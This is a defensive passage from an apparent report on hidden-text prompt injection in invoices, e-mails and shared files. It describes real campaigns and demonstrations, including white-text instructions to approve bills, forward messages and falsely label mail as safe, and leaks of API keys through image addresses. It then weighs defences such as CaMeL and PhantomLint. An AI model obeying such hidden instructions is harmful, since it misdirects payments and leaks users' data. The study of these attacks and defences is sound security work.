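**quantity billed ≤ quantity delivered, and price billed ≤ price ordered × (1 + tolerance)**

The tolerance stops small price differences from holding up a bill. If it is 2 per cent, the sender could add $196, raising the total to $9,996, and stay below the manager's limit. The installation charge fails the test because nobody ordered it. Hidden text can't create a purchase order or a delivery record, because the company keeps both itself. But bills for rent, legal advice and subscriptions often have neither, so the main check is the person who approves them.

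The manager who approves the toner bill may see only a short AI-written summary and a button. Hidden text could add a false statement that the finance director has already agreed, or a false due date that makes the bill look late. In a well-designed system, only a click by a logged-in approver counts as approval, so the false statement can't approve the bill by itself, but it could persuade a busy manager to click. Fraudsters already use false reassurance on people. SecurityInfoWatch's *Trustmi Identifies Two Emerging Payment Fraud Threats in First Half of 2026* (2026) describes techniques that rely on fabricated approvals and fake documents.

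Finally, the payment software groups the approved bills into a batch, which a second employee releases to the bank. The software works from the record and the master file and doesn't read the invoice again, so hidden text can affect the payment only through something it changed earlier. Some banks also check that the payee's name matches the account before they send the money.

### What hiding adds to ordinary invoice fraud

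A fraudster can put a false bank account on a bill without using hidden text. Sublime Security's *Fake W-9 leaves evidence of multiple financial fraud attacks* describes one such scam, in which the fraudster forged an e-mail thread about a purchase and supplied a recycled W-9, a US tax form that suppliers give to customers.

Smalley (2026), in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails*, describes an August 2026 campaign of more than a million invoice-scam e-mails. The senders posed as top executives and told accounts payable departments to pay nearly $50,000. The e-mails contained many HTML comments, which readers normally don't see. Microsoft treated the comments as a sign that AI had helped to write the templates, and Smalley mentions no instructions for AI tools in them.

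Hidden text in an invoice is most useful to a fraudster when a person checks the page but the software takes the payment details from the text layer. The clerk sees the supplier's real account and approves the bill, but the software has recorded the fraudster's account. To prevent this, the clerk has to check both the page and the details that will go to the bank. Hidden text is unnecessary if the company pays whatever account appears on the bill, because the fraudster can print the account openly, and it achieves nothing if the company pays only the account on file.

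Small companies are probably the most likely to lack such checks. Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* cites a warning from Australia's national cyber security agency that criminals often target small businesses because their payment approvals and account changes rely on trust and e-mail. A company where one person pays the bills without purchase orders or a master file has few ways to stop a false record, whatever its cause.

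### Filling in fields and taking actions

In the examples so far, the AI only fills in fields and writes summaries. Some companies also let an agent approve bills, forward messages or edit supplier records, and the same hidden text can then trigger those actions.

| Hidden text | AI that only fills in fields | Agent with the power to act |
|---|---|---|
| A false bank account | The wrong account appears in the invoice record | The agent may change the account in the master file |
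| A false statement that the director approved the bill | The statement may appear in the summary | The agent may approve the bill |
| A request to forward the message | Nothing happens, because the AI can't send mail | The agent may forward the message |
| A false due date | The bill may move up the queue | The agent may schedule an early payment |

The change to the master file is the most serious. Comparing the invoice with the file normally stops payment to a false account, but if the agent has changed the file, the two match. The change also stays in the file, so payments for later, genuine invoices go to the fraudster too. If the supplier bills $9,800 a month and takes three months to complain, the company will have sent $29,400 to the wrong account. The company can avoid this by letting the agent propose a change but having the employee who makes the call-back edit the file.

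An approval limit caps the loss on each bill but not the total. If an agent can approve anything up to $10,000, ten false bills for $9,800 would cost the company $98,000. A second limit, on how much the agent can approve per day or per supplier, would help.

Kunsavalikar's *From Text File to Data Breach* describes a hypothetical agent that starts whenever a supplier uploads an invoice to cloud storage. It reads the file, checks for anomalies and writes a security report. The scenario comes from a security vendor and is not a real incident, but the agent's job is realistic. The supplier uploads the invoice through the normal route, and the danger comes from how the company designed the agent. The agent needs only to read one file and write one report. Any further access, such as to other suppliers' files, just gives an attacker more to target.

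It can be hard to tell whether an AI tool can take actions. Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes a mail assistant that leaked messages when its user asked for a summary of recent mail. An injection in one email made the assistant submit the contents of dozens of others, including financial and legal ones, to an attacker's online form. The assistant's security settings let it load images from the Google address that hosts such forms, and the form stored any data included in the request. Superhuman has fixed the flaw. A company that buys a tool only for summaries should still ask whether the tool can load images or open links.

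### Hybrid electronic invoices

A hybrid electronic invoice contains two versions of the bill by design. It opens as an ordinary PDF, but the file also has an attachment in XML, a format that labels each piece of data for software. Germany's ZUGFeRD and France's Factur-X are well-known examples and now share one technical specification. In the XML, the total of the toner bill would look like this:

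```
<ram:DuePayableAmount>9800.00</ram:DuePayableAmount>
```

A clerk normally sees only the page, while the accounting software takes the amount, the tax and the bank account from the XML. The file format doesn't require the two versions to match. They could differ because the sender is dishonest or because a supplier's software is faulty.

This can happen without a language model making a mistake, because a program that reads the XML copies the amount whether or not it is correct. The first two factors in the formula for the four conditions are therefore close to 1, and only the later checks can prevent a loss.

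Companies often validate the XML when it arrives. The rules of EN 16931, the European standard for electronic invoices, include arithmetic checks, such as whether the line amounts add up to the stated sum of the lines. An invoice will fail if the sender changes only that sum, but it can pass if the sender changes a line and all the totals that depend on it, because the rules don't compare the XML with the page.

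Under German tax guidance, the XML takes priority when it differs from the visible page, so a clerk who checks only the page may be checking the wrong version. Approval software can solve this by displaying the XML's values as a readable bill. The clerk can then check them against the purchase order and the master file, as with any other invoice.

If software takes its data from the XML in a hybrid invoice and ignores the text layer, white text on the page never reaches the model. But the XML has free-text fields for notes and item descriptions, and a command in one of those could reach an AI tool that summarises the invoice.

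### The fake Booking.com invoice

Attackers have used hidden text in real invoice scams. On 6 September 2025, someone sent an e-mail disguised as an invoice from the travel site Booking.com. According to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*, the security company StrongestLayer found a large block of hidden text in it. Some of the text was irrelevant remarks in several languages, probably meant to confuse filters that detect a message's language. The rest was an instruction for a language model to classify the e-mail as harmless and a ready-made assessment describing it as a routine notice from a business partner.

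The sender was trying to run malicious code, not collect on the invoice. The attachment was an HTML file that exploited Follina, a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2022. The attacker's code then downloaded another file, which contained more text aimed at AI scanners. The hidden text in the e-mail therefore targeted the mail filter, at the first step of the walk-through, and the later payment controls would not have stopped it. An up-to-date copy of Windows would have blocked the exploit even if the filter had let the message through. SC Media reports no evidence that the text fooled a scanner.

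### The $88,000 invoices

On 22 October 2026, the e-mail security company Sublime Security saw a campaign that came much closer to accounts payable. Its post about the campaign, *Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents*, is dated 26 October and appears in the company's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the campaign in detail.

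The e-mails carried invoices for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a North American cybersecurity company. Most went to financial controllers, who manage a company's accounts. The senders posed as the target company's chief executive or a co-founder, forged earlier messages in the thread, and offered a 10 per cent discount that was about to expire.

All of this was for the human reader. The e-mail's HTML also contained a passage hidden in two ways, with tiny white type and invisible Unicode tag characters. It was a request to forward the e-mail, with its PDF unchanged, to an address that looked like one for confirming accounts payable. Trent thinks the sender had researched the targets, because the address included a variation on the controller's username.

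The request to forward the bill may be more likely to work than an order to pay it, because it is more modest and forwarding bills is a normal task for a mail assistant. If the message reached the accounts payable team, it would come from the controller's account, which staff are more likely to trust than a stranger's. It might also start an automatic intake process.

Forwarding still only gets the bill to the first step. A company that had never dealt with the supplier would have no purchase order, delivery record or master file entry for it. Somebody would have to create that entry, and the $88,000 bill is far above the $10,000 limit in the toner example. The attack would be most likely to work at a company where an apparent request from the chief executive is enough to skip those steps.

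Trent reports that Sublime tried the message on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some recognised the injection and advised the user to report the message. These tests give little evidence of how often an agent with a forwarding tool would have sent the message on. Trent does not mention any company that paid.

In both campaigns, the hidden text was in the e-mail, not in an invoice PDF. A company that removed hidden text from its PDFs but gave its mail assistant the raw HTML of each message would have been exposed to both. Putting the text in the e-mail is also easier for the attacker, because one hidden passage can reach both the mail filter and the assistant, even if neither opens the attachment.

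*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a third example, described by the security company Barracuda. An invoice e-mail contained a hidden request for the AI that summarises the inbox to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. The AI needs no power to act, because the employee who reads the summary makes the change. The employee may also trust a task list from the company's own software more than an e-mail from outside. A call-back to the supplier would expose the fraud. Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and changes to supplier records, but that works only if the approver checks something other than the AI's summary.

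### How common is it?

Most hidden text in malicious e-mail seems meant to get the message past a filter. Bertiger and Wescott of Sublime gave two examples in May 2026. A fake cloud-storage notice contained the small print of an Adidas newsletter in zero-size type, and a fake health-insurance message contained a passage from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. Neither passage contained instructions. The senders apparently hoped that so much harmless text would make a filter less likely to flag the message.

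This trick, called text salting, is older than language models. A simple filter multiplies the evidence from each word:

**odds of phishing = odds before reading × ratio for word 1 × ratio for word 2 × …**

Each ratio is how often the word appears in phishing divided by how often it appears in honest mail. Three suspicious words that are each ten times as common in phishing together multiply the odds that a message is phishing by 1,000. If the sender also hides ten words that are each half as common in phishing, those multiply the odds by 1/1,024, which brings them almost back to their starting value. Modern filters are more sophisticated and also consider the sender and the links, but a large amount of innocent text can still make them misclassify a borderline message.

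Bertiger and Wescott call this "indirect prompt injection", which can be confusing because the term usually means something else. Sublime calls an attack indirect if it tries to change a security tool's verdict, and direct if it tries to make an agent do something. Usually, an attack is called indirect if it arrives in material that the model was given to read, which is true of both the forwarding request and the order to the Booking.com scanner. It is doubtful whether salting with an old newsletter counts as either kind, since it contains no command and no false statement about the message.

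How prompt injection is defined matters when reading Sublime's figures. Bertiger and Wescott write that they see prompt injection "in headline form", meaning attempts to make an AI do something it shouldn't, less than 1 per cent of the time. They don't give the total behind that percentage, so the number of e-mails can't be calculated. A month later, Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, wrote that attempts to get a verdict of harmless made up almost all the injection that Sublime had seen in real attacks.

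They also described a more elaborate attempt in phishing messages with subject lines about payments. Small grey text below a long blank space imitated a browser's record of its open tabs, then switched to the first person, as if an AI model were describing its own rules. The text did not include a request for payment and seems to have been meant only to distract an AI scanner from a link to a fake login page.

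Underhill (2026), in *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting*, reports that Barracuda had counted more than a million such phishing e-mails since April 2026. But in IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI*, Wescott cites "a few dozen" unique cases in one week. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because a sender can put the same hidden passage in hundreds of thousands of messages.

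Barracuda and Sublime disagree more clearly about whether salting works. Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026) describes it as effective against both traditional and AI-powered filters. Wescott told IT Brew that Sublime had not seen it succeed, but that it could. Both companies sell e-mail security, so Barracuda has a reason to stress the threat and Sublime has a reason to stress that its product can handle it. Sublime may also miss successful attacks, since a message that fooled its filter might never appear in its records.

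The biggest surge on record, a wave of business-finance spam that began in February 2026, apparently involved no injection. The senders used invisible tag characters to get past filters. Microsoft reports that the daily count peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February. The messages stopped almost completely every weekend, and the high volumes ended after 15 May. The broader campaign started before the senders adopted the characters and continued after they dropped them.

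The trick doesn't seem to have helped them much against Microsoft. More than 99 per cent of the messages set off checks that did not depend on spotting the characters, such as checks on the reputation of the sender or the link. Before the surge, most of the messages Microsoft found with these characters, apart from those with flag emojis, came from security products, mailbox providers and researchers testing the technique.

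Even this surge was small compared with phishing as a whole. Paubox, an e-mail company, cites Microsoft's count of 8.3 billion phishing e-mails in the first quarter of 2026, or about 92 million a day. The peak of 2.37 million is about 2.6 per cent of that daily average. The comparison is rough, because the two counts may not cover exactly the same mail.

These figures count e-mails, mostly ones whose hidden text was meant for a filter. They don't measure how many invoices contain hidden instructions for an accounts payable tool. Mascellino notes that Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign in its October research was. The public evidence for hidden requests aimed at payment work is therefore a few examples, with no reliable rate.

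### Has anyone lost money?

None of these reports documents a loss caused by hidden text in an invoice file. In the spring of 2026, Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) reported only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection of any kind.

The simplest explanation is that such losses are rare. Invoice fraud works without hidden text, and the usual controls stop many false records whatever their cause. Until recently, few companies let an agent change a supplier's bank account.

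Some losses could also have occurred without anyone recognizing hidden text as the cause. A company that discovers a payment to the wrong account will probably look for a forged e-mail, a hacked mailbox or a typing error. The invoice looks normal, and the payment record shows which account the software entered but not why. To trace the loss to hidden text, an investigator would need both the original file and the text the model received, and many companies may keep only the PDF.

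## Which documents and systems are most exposed

Invoices make a good target because a stranger can send one and get money in return. Loan applications have the same weakness, but a contract or a court filing is harder to exploit. Five questions give a rough idea of how exposed a document is:

1. Can outsiders submit it?
2. Does the sender gain from the decision?
3. Does the software use the text layer, or the stored text of an e-mail or Word file?
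4. Does anyone read the original?
5. Can the system take actions or reach private data?

More people will try hidden-text injection when access is easy and a gain is likely. The other three answers help show whether the hidden text gets extracted, whether something acts on the output, and whether a check stops it. The questions don't cover whether the model follows the text or treats it as true, because that depends more on the model and the prompt than on the type of document.

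### Nine types of document

| Document | Outsiders can submit it | Sender gains | Text layer used | Someone reads the original | System can act or reach private data | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mails | Yes, anyone | Often | Almost always | Sometimes only a summary | Often the whole mailbox | Very high |
| Shared-drive files | Anyone who can share a file | Indirectly, from stolen data | Usually | Often nobody | Often the whole drive | Very high |
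| Invoices | Yes | Money | Usually | Usually, but some staff see only the record | Sometimes | High |
| Loan applications | Yes | Money | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes | High |
| Résumés | Yes | A job | Usually | Often only the shortlisted ones | Rarely | Medium |
| Manuscripts | Yes | Publication | Usually | Reviewers are supposed to | Rarely | Medium |
| Expense receipts | Mostly employees | Small sums | Less often, as many are photographs | Sometimes | Sometimes | Medium |
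| Contracts | The other party | Better terms | Usually | Usually a lawyer | Rarely | Low |
| Court filings | The parties | A ruling | Often | Usually the judge and the other side | Rarely | Low |

The most important factor in the ranking is what the system can do, because that determines how much damage an attack could cause. An assistant connected to a mailbox could leak thousands of messages, while a résumé tool can at worst recommend the wrong candidate. The second factor is whether anyone reads the original document, because a reader won't see white text but may notice that the AI's summary doesn't match the page.

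The table's answers are judgements about common practice, and a particular company may differ. For example, a contract tool that copies payment terms into a database nobody checks is more exposed than the table shows. Ranking by known attempts would move résumés and manuscripts up. About one in 100 résumés in the hireEZ study contained hidden text, and Murray sees a growing trend towards hidden instructions in manuscripts.

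Counting the risky answers would be misleading, because one safe answer can outweigh the rest, as when a lender accepts applications only on paper.

### A bank statement with a better credit rating

*Prompt Injection Exploits Invisible PDF Text to Pass Credit Score Analysis* describes a demonstration banking app that the software security company Snyk built to rate customers' credit. The app extracts the text of a customer's financial statement from a PDF and sends it to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, with instructions to answer in one word ("excellent", "fair" or "poor") and to rate customers with high expenses and low income as poor.

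The original statement was rated "poor". Snyk then made a copy that looked the same but contained white text, and the copy was rated "excellent". Some of the white text was false facts, including $5,000 in savings and more than five years without a missed payment. The rest was an instruction to give an excellent rating and record that the bank manager had signed it off.

The app followed some common advice by putting the bank's rules and the customer's text in separate messages and asking for a one-word answer, but neither measure prevented the false rating. The evidence is a video of a single old model, run with a setting that makes its answers vary, so it doesn't show how often the trick works. It also doesn't show whether the false facts or the command in the hidden text changed the rating, because the two were used together.

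The bank is fictional, and Snyk doesn't present a corrected version of the app. A real lender could check the claimed savings and payment history against its own records or a credit agency's. That would expose the false claims even if the model treated them as true.

### A poisoned file in Google Drive

In 2025, Michael Bargury demonstrated an attack using Connectors, a feature that lets ChatGPT search a user's files in services such as Google Drive and SharePoint. He hid text in a fake meeting policy by making it white and size one. The hidden text included a cover story that the user was a developer with an urgent deadline, and an instruction to search the victim's Drive for API keys (passwords that programs use) and add them to the end of an image's web address.

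To display an image, the user's device has to request it from the server that holds it. The request includes the full address, so whoever controls the server receives the keys without the victim having to click on anything.

OpenAI had anticipated leaks of this kind. Zenity Labs' own account, *AgentFlayer*, describes a first attempt that failed because ChatGPT checked the address and refused to load the image. The researchers then moved the image to a large cloud service whose addresses passed the check, and the service's logs recorded the keys.

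The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reports that OpenAI quickly patched the specific flaw. It also states that sharing the file with victims was enough, but in the demonstration the victim still had to ask ChatGPT a question. OpenAI later published a paper on preventing leaks through web addresses. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, small amounts of information could still get out. Even a small leak could expose a password or an account number.

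Schneier concluded from the demonstration that no AI agent was secure against such attacks. The patch doesn't contradict this, because it blocked one way of getting data out of ChatGPT but didn't stop the model from following hidden instructions.

### A false warning in Gmail

Hidden text can do harm even when the AI tool only writes summaries. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a weakness that a researcher reported to 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for rewarding people who find flaws in AI products. The researcher sent an e-mail with hidden text, in white or zero-size type, instructing the AI tool to end its summary with a phone number to call and a warning that the reader's Gmail password had been compromised. The instruction was labelled as if it came from an administrator.

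When the recipient clicked "Summarize this email", Google's Gemini added the warning to its summary. The recipient could easily have taken it for a message from Google and phoned the attacker. The e-mail needed no link or attachment, so a spam filter had little to flag. 0DIN rated the social impact as moderate because an attacker could send the message in bulk but still needed each recipient to act. In another test, a reporter got Gemini to include links to phishing sites, according to Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI*.

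Google told Kovacs that it had no evidence of anyone using this method in an attack (*Google Gemini Tricked Into Showing Phishing Message Hidden in Email*). It responded to the report with a set of general defences instead of a single patch. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), published a month before the disclosure, had already listed most of them. They include models that filter out malicious instructions, reminders to Gemini to stick to the user's task, and the removal of suspicious links from its answers. Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini for Workspace has been exploited to send emails* reports that Google was still introducing some of these defences when the weakness became public.

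Removing links would not have removed the phone number, so Figueroa recommended scanning Gemini's answers for phone numbers and urgent security language, and deleting invisible text before Gemini receives it. Google now tells users that Gemini may warn them about malicious content, leave it out of the answer, or decline to answer.

This was a change from 2024, when the security company HiddenLayer reported similar problems in Gmail and Google Slides and Google classified them as intended behaviour (SC Media, *Gemini for Workspace susceptible to indirect prompt injection, researchers say*). By April 2026, *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) described a permanent programme of finding attacks, generating variants and retraining the defences. Gavish, who works on Google's AI security team, writes that indirect prompt injection is "not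 the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

### Why one file can affect many questions

In Bargury's demonstration, the victim asked about a meeting, and ChatGPT found the file with the hidden text while looking for an answer. Many companies have similar document search systems. When an employee asks a question, the system searches thousands of files for passages that might help a model answer it.

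Like a chatbot reading a long PDF, the system works with chunks of text. It prepares by converting each chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way and compares the two lists:

**similarity = (q · c) ÷ (|q| × |c|)**

Here q is the question's list and c is a chunk's list. The score is close to 1 when the two lists follow the same pattern, which usually means the texts are about the same subject. The system pastes the highest-scoring chunks, often five to 20 of them, into the prompt.

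A payment tool normally processes an invoice once, but a search system can retrieve the same chunk repeatedly. If employees ask 400 questions a day and the system retrieves a chunk with hidden text for one question in 200, the text reaches the model twice a day, or about 500 times in a working year. The hidden text stays in the index until someone removes it, and deleting the original file may not be enough if the index keeps its own copy.

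An AI tool may follow instructions hidden in a file that the employee using it has never heard of. In one of HiddenLayer's 2024 tests, researchers asked Gemini to summarise a document in Google Drive, and it followed a joke instruction hidden in a different document in a shared folder.

Access rights make the problem worse because a search system can usually open whatever the person asking can open. If a supplier shares a file with hidden text and the finance director later asks a related question, the hidden text reaches a model that can also search the payroll. Zenity Labs warns that a dishonest employee could add hidden text to every document they can edit.

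The hidden text still has to be in one of the chosen chunks, which gives some protection, but a sender can often guess what people will search for. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that a job applicant can use the public job advertisement to write a résumé that ranks among the top results.

A company can keep outsiders' files in a separate index and search that index only when a question requires those files. Some answers will then miss useful information, such as a delivery date that appears only in a supplier's letter. Listing the files behind each answer also helps, because employees can spot any that shouldn't have been used.

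### Changing what comes in

Some exposure comes from how a company receives and reads documents. Receiving them through a website with a login keeps out strangers and makes dishonest suppliers easier to trace, but adds work for honest ones. Reading page images instead of the text layer keeps out white text, but takes more computing and loses some accuracy. Having an employee open every original uses up much of the time the AI tool was meant to save.

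A company can base payment on records that its suppliers don't control, as the three-way match does.

Hidden text may still reach the model, so developers also limit what a misled model can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that once an agent has read text from an outsider, that text should be unable to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can meet this standard. An agent with a narrow job, such as processing invoices, is more likely to meet it.

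### Keeping the reader apart from the tools

Suppose a manager asks an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accountants. If the same model reads the files and sends the email, hidden text in one file could make it send other files to an attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest using a separate model for each file, with no tools, that only answers yes or no to whether the file is an invoice. The agent then sends the files marked "yes". Hidden text in a file can then at most cause that file to be sent to the accountants, which an attacker could also achieve by writing a real invoice.

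CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, extends this idea to more complicated tasks. One model receives the user's request and writes a short program, without reading any outside documents. A second model reads the documents but has no tools. For the toner bill, the program might be:

```
invoice = read_file("invoice.pdf")
total = reader("What is the total?", invoice)
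account = look_up_account("toner supplier")
schedule_payment(account, total)
```

Here `reader` is the model without tools. A hidden request to forward the invoice has no effect, because the program has no code to forward anything. A hidden bank account number has no effect either, because the program takes the account from the company's own records. But a hidden false total could still end up in `total`.

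CaMeL can also deal with that. The software that runs the program keeps track of where each value came from and checks the company's rules before using a tool. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example of a suitable rule:

**always: if the agent sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from untrusted text**

The four-line program breaks this rule because its total comes from the invoice. The company would have to use the amount in the purchase order or ask an employee to confirm the total. *CaMeLoT* adds a check of the whole program before it starts, so that an agent doesn't work on a task for an hour before the software blocks the last step. The check can reject some safe programs because it covers every way a loop might run.

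*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection against agents, while completing a comparable share of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports a weakness in systems with several agents. The researchers split AgentDojo's tools among agents that take instructions from a central one and compared three designs: no CaMeL, CaMeL in each agent, and a new version called multi-CaMeL.

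| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

In each of the few attacks that got past ordinary CaMeL, the central agent copied text from an outside source into its instructions for another agent, which treated the text as a trusted request. In accounts payable, this could happen if one agent summarised an invoice and the central agent pasted the summary into a message to the payments agent. Multi-CaMeL sends outside text separately, and the model that plans the next agent's actions can't read it.

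Each single-model percentage comes from 949 attempts, so a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4 per cent. The researchers also ran CaMeL without any rules about where values may come from. The zeros therefore show that outside text didn't add new actions, but they don't show whether it could put a false total in a payment the agent was already going to make.

In a separate test, CaMeL also lowered the share of multi-step professional tasks that the agents completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two.

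GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the design made it less useful for no measured gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues say the test may not include strong enough attacks, and that in large trials, attackers who adapt have beaten every leading model. A company deciding whether to use CaMeL has to judge how far to rely on a model's good record against known attacks.

Another design, in *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026), allowed no successful attacks on AgentDojo even when the attacker kept adapting, but that result assumed an ideal list of permitted actions for each task. *AutoDojo* (2026) explains that defences of this kind don't have to recognise an injection, but do need a clear description of what the agent is supposed to do. That description is easy to write for paying an invoice that matches a purchase order, but much harder for a request such as "deal with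 my inbox".

Planning before reading has another drawback, which *Twin Agent* (2026) notes: the plan can't account for information that appears only in the document, unless the system can revise the plan. If a supposed invoice turns out to be a refund, a program written to schedule a payment is the wrong one.

### Why fixed fields do not stop a false value

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) proposes using set fields, like those in many invoice tools, as a security rule. The model that reads outside text can pass only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list to the model that acts, so the acting model never receives free text from outside.

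One of the researchers' test agents shops online and uses customer reviews to choose a product. The reading model scores each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and, separately, on how relevant it is. The acting model receives the median scores, so an instruction hidden in a review doesn't reach it. The researchers also built agents that schedule meetings and fix software bugs, and no injected command succeeded against any of the protected versions.

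Fields block commands because they have room for very little information:

**bits in a field = log₂(number of possible values)**

A yes-or-no field holds one bit, a three-way credit rating about 1.6 bits, and a ten-digit account number about 33 bits, enough to encode seven letters. A long list of numbers could encode a whole sentence, so Jacob and colleagues also limit the length of lists.

An attacker who wants money may not need the AI tool to write a sentence, though. Changing a single value from "approved: no" to "approved: yes" can be enough. Software can check that a value has the right form, but it needs another source to check that the value is true. In Snyk's demonstration, "excellent" was one of the three permitted answers, so a program that allowed only those three would still have accepted it. A false account number can also have the right number of digits.

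Jacob and colleagues say their design is not meant to stop misleading information. The shopping agent still has some protection, because one false score among nine honest ones barely moves the median. An invoice lacks this protection because its total comes from a single sender, who may be the attacker, and there are no honest copies to compare it with.

Fixed fields also lose information. A supplier's note that half the order will arrive next month doesn't fit in a field for an amount or a date. The designer can add a field for partial deliveries, but only by anticipating the need. A free-text field for notes is safe only if a person reads it and a model that can take actions does not.

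### Limiting permissions

A common rule is to give an agent the same access as the person using it. This stops employees from using the agent to read files they aren't allowed to see, but it gives an invoice tool more access than it needs, since the tool needs much less than a clerk does.

An injected instruction can leak data only if the AI tool has both access to the data and a way to send it out. The second requirement is easy to overlook. Willison (2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could send e-mail to its user's inbox without asking. Although these messages went only to the user, the inbox displayed images in them, and loading an image could pass private data to an attacker, as it did in the Drive demonstration.

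Closing these routes usually removes a useful feature. Google stops Gemini from displaying images from outside addresses, so users also lose harmless pictures. In another case that Willison describes, researchers got Anthropic's Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic responded by preventing Claude's web-page tool from following links in the pages it fetched, which made it harder for Claude to move from one page to the next.

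### Requiring approval

Some actions, such as changing a supplier's bank account, are useful enough to allow but too risky to automate, so the software waits for a person to approve them. Gemini does this before some risky steps, including deleting calendar events.

Asking people for approval too often makes their checks less effective. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. If a company receives 200 invoices a day and a proper check takes three minutes, checking them all takes ten hours. An employee with one hour for the job will probably start approving invoices without reading them. If the software asks only about new bank accounts and unusually large bills, and there are six of those a day, the checks take 18 minutes.

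The approval screen should show the exact action and the evidence for it, such as the new account number next to the one on file, not just an AI-written summary. Even a careful person can miss some attacks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an outgoing e-mail that looks normal but carries stolen data in invisible characters. Ordinary software can look for those characters before the message is sent.

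## Finding and removing hidden text before the model reads it

Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the harm hidden text can do after the model has read it. A company can also scan each invoice for hidden text when it arrives, then remove the text or hold the invoice for a person to check. Invisible Unicode characters are the easiest kind to find, because software can recognise them by their code numbers alone.

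### Stripping invisible characters

The tag characters sit in one continuous block of Unicode, so a filter for them needs a single rule:

**keep a character if its code is below 0xE0000 or above 0xE007F**

If someone has hidden "marigold" in tag characters inside the word "Toner", the filter drops eight characters and leaves the five visible letters.

AWS warns that a filter written in Java can fail if it goes through the text only once. Java stores each tag character as two halves. When the filter removes a complete tag character from between two stray halves, those halves can join to form a new one. AWS recommends a filter that also deletes stray halves and repeats the process until the text stops changing.

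Zero-width characters are harder to remove safely, because some Indian scripts and many emojis need them. *Reverse CAPTCHA* therefore recommends filtering out the patterns found in hidden codes, rather than deleting every zero-width character. A long unbroken run of these characters would be one sign of a hidden code, because hiding a word takes far more of them than any ordinary word needs.

Barach's résumé filter also replaces lookalike letters from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "а", with their Latin counterparts. This exposes disguised words in an English résumé, but it would garble an invoice written in Cyrillic.

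A company should strip invisible characters before running any check that depends on wording, because those characters can break up the words the check looks for. It should also keep the original file and record what it removed, since the deleted characters may be the only evidence of an attack. Stripping invisible characters doesn't remove white text, which consists of ordinary letters.

### Comparing the text with the page

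Murray's PhantomLint looks for words that are in a file but not on the page. It works in five steps:

1. It extracts the text in blocks and notes where each block sits on the page.
2. It searches each block for passages similar in meaning to a list of ten suspicious phrases, such as a request for a positive review.
3. If it finds one, it renders the small area of the page that the block occupies.
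4. It runs OCR on that image.
5. It reports a hidden prompt if the suspicious passage includes words that OCR did not find.

The comparison in the last two steps is a subtraction:

**hidden words = words in the extracted block − words that OCR finds in the same place**

If an invoice contains a sentence in white text asking an AI reviewer for a favourable report, OCR returns nothing for that strip, so PhantomLint counts every word of the sentence as hidden. This check doesn't depend on whether the sender used white letters, tiny type or a doctored font. PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR, because OCR can sometimes read faint letters that a person would miss.

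Murray tested the tool on 26 specially made documents that covered nine ways of hiding text, and it found the hidden prompt in all of them. It also found at least part of the hidden prompt in each of 113 real documents, mostly CVs and research papers. On 3,257 papers accepted by the ICML conference in 2025, it raised only three alarms. All three were false, which is a false-alarm rate of 0.092 per cent. They occurred because OCR had misread text near harmless sentences that resembled the listed phrases.

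The perfect detection score is good evidence that PhantomLint can find familiar commands, but not that it can find unusual ones. Murray found most of the real documents by searching Google for wording known from earlier hidden prompts, and PhantomLint's list contains similar wording. A white sentence stating that the finance director approved the toner bill on 3 March resembles nothing on the list, so PhantomLint would probably never run OCR on it. PhantomLint also ignores numbers when it compares the two versions, so it could miss a hidden false total.

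A company could drop the list and compare every word, but OCR errors would then cause many more false alarms. Suppose OCR misreads one word in 200, an invented figure. The chance of at least one error in a 150-word invoice would be

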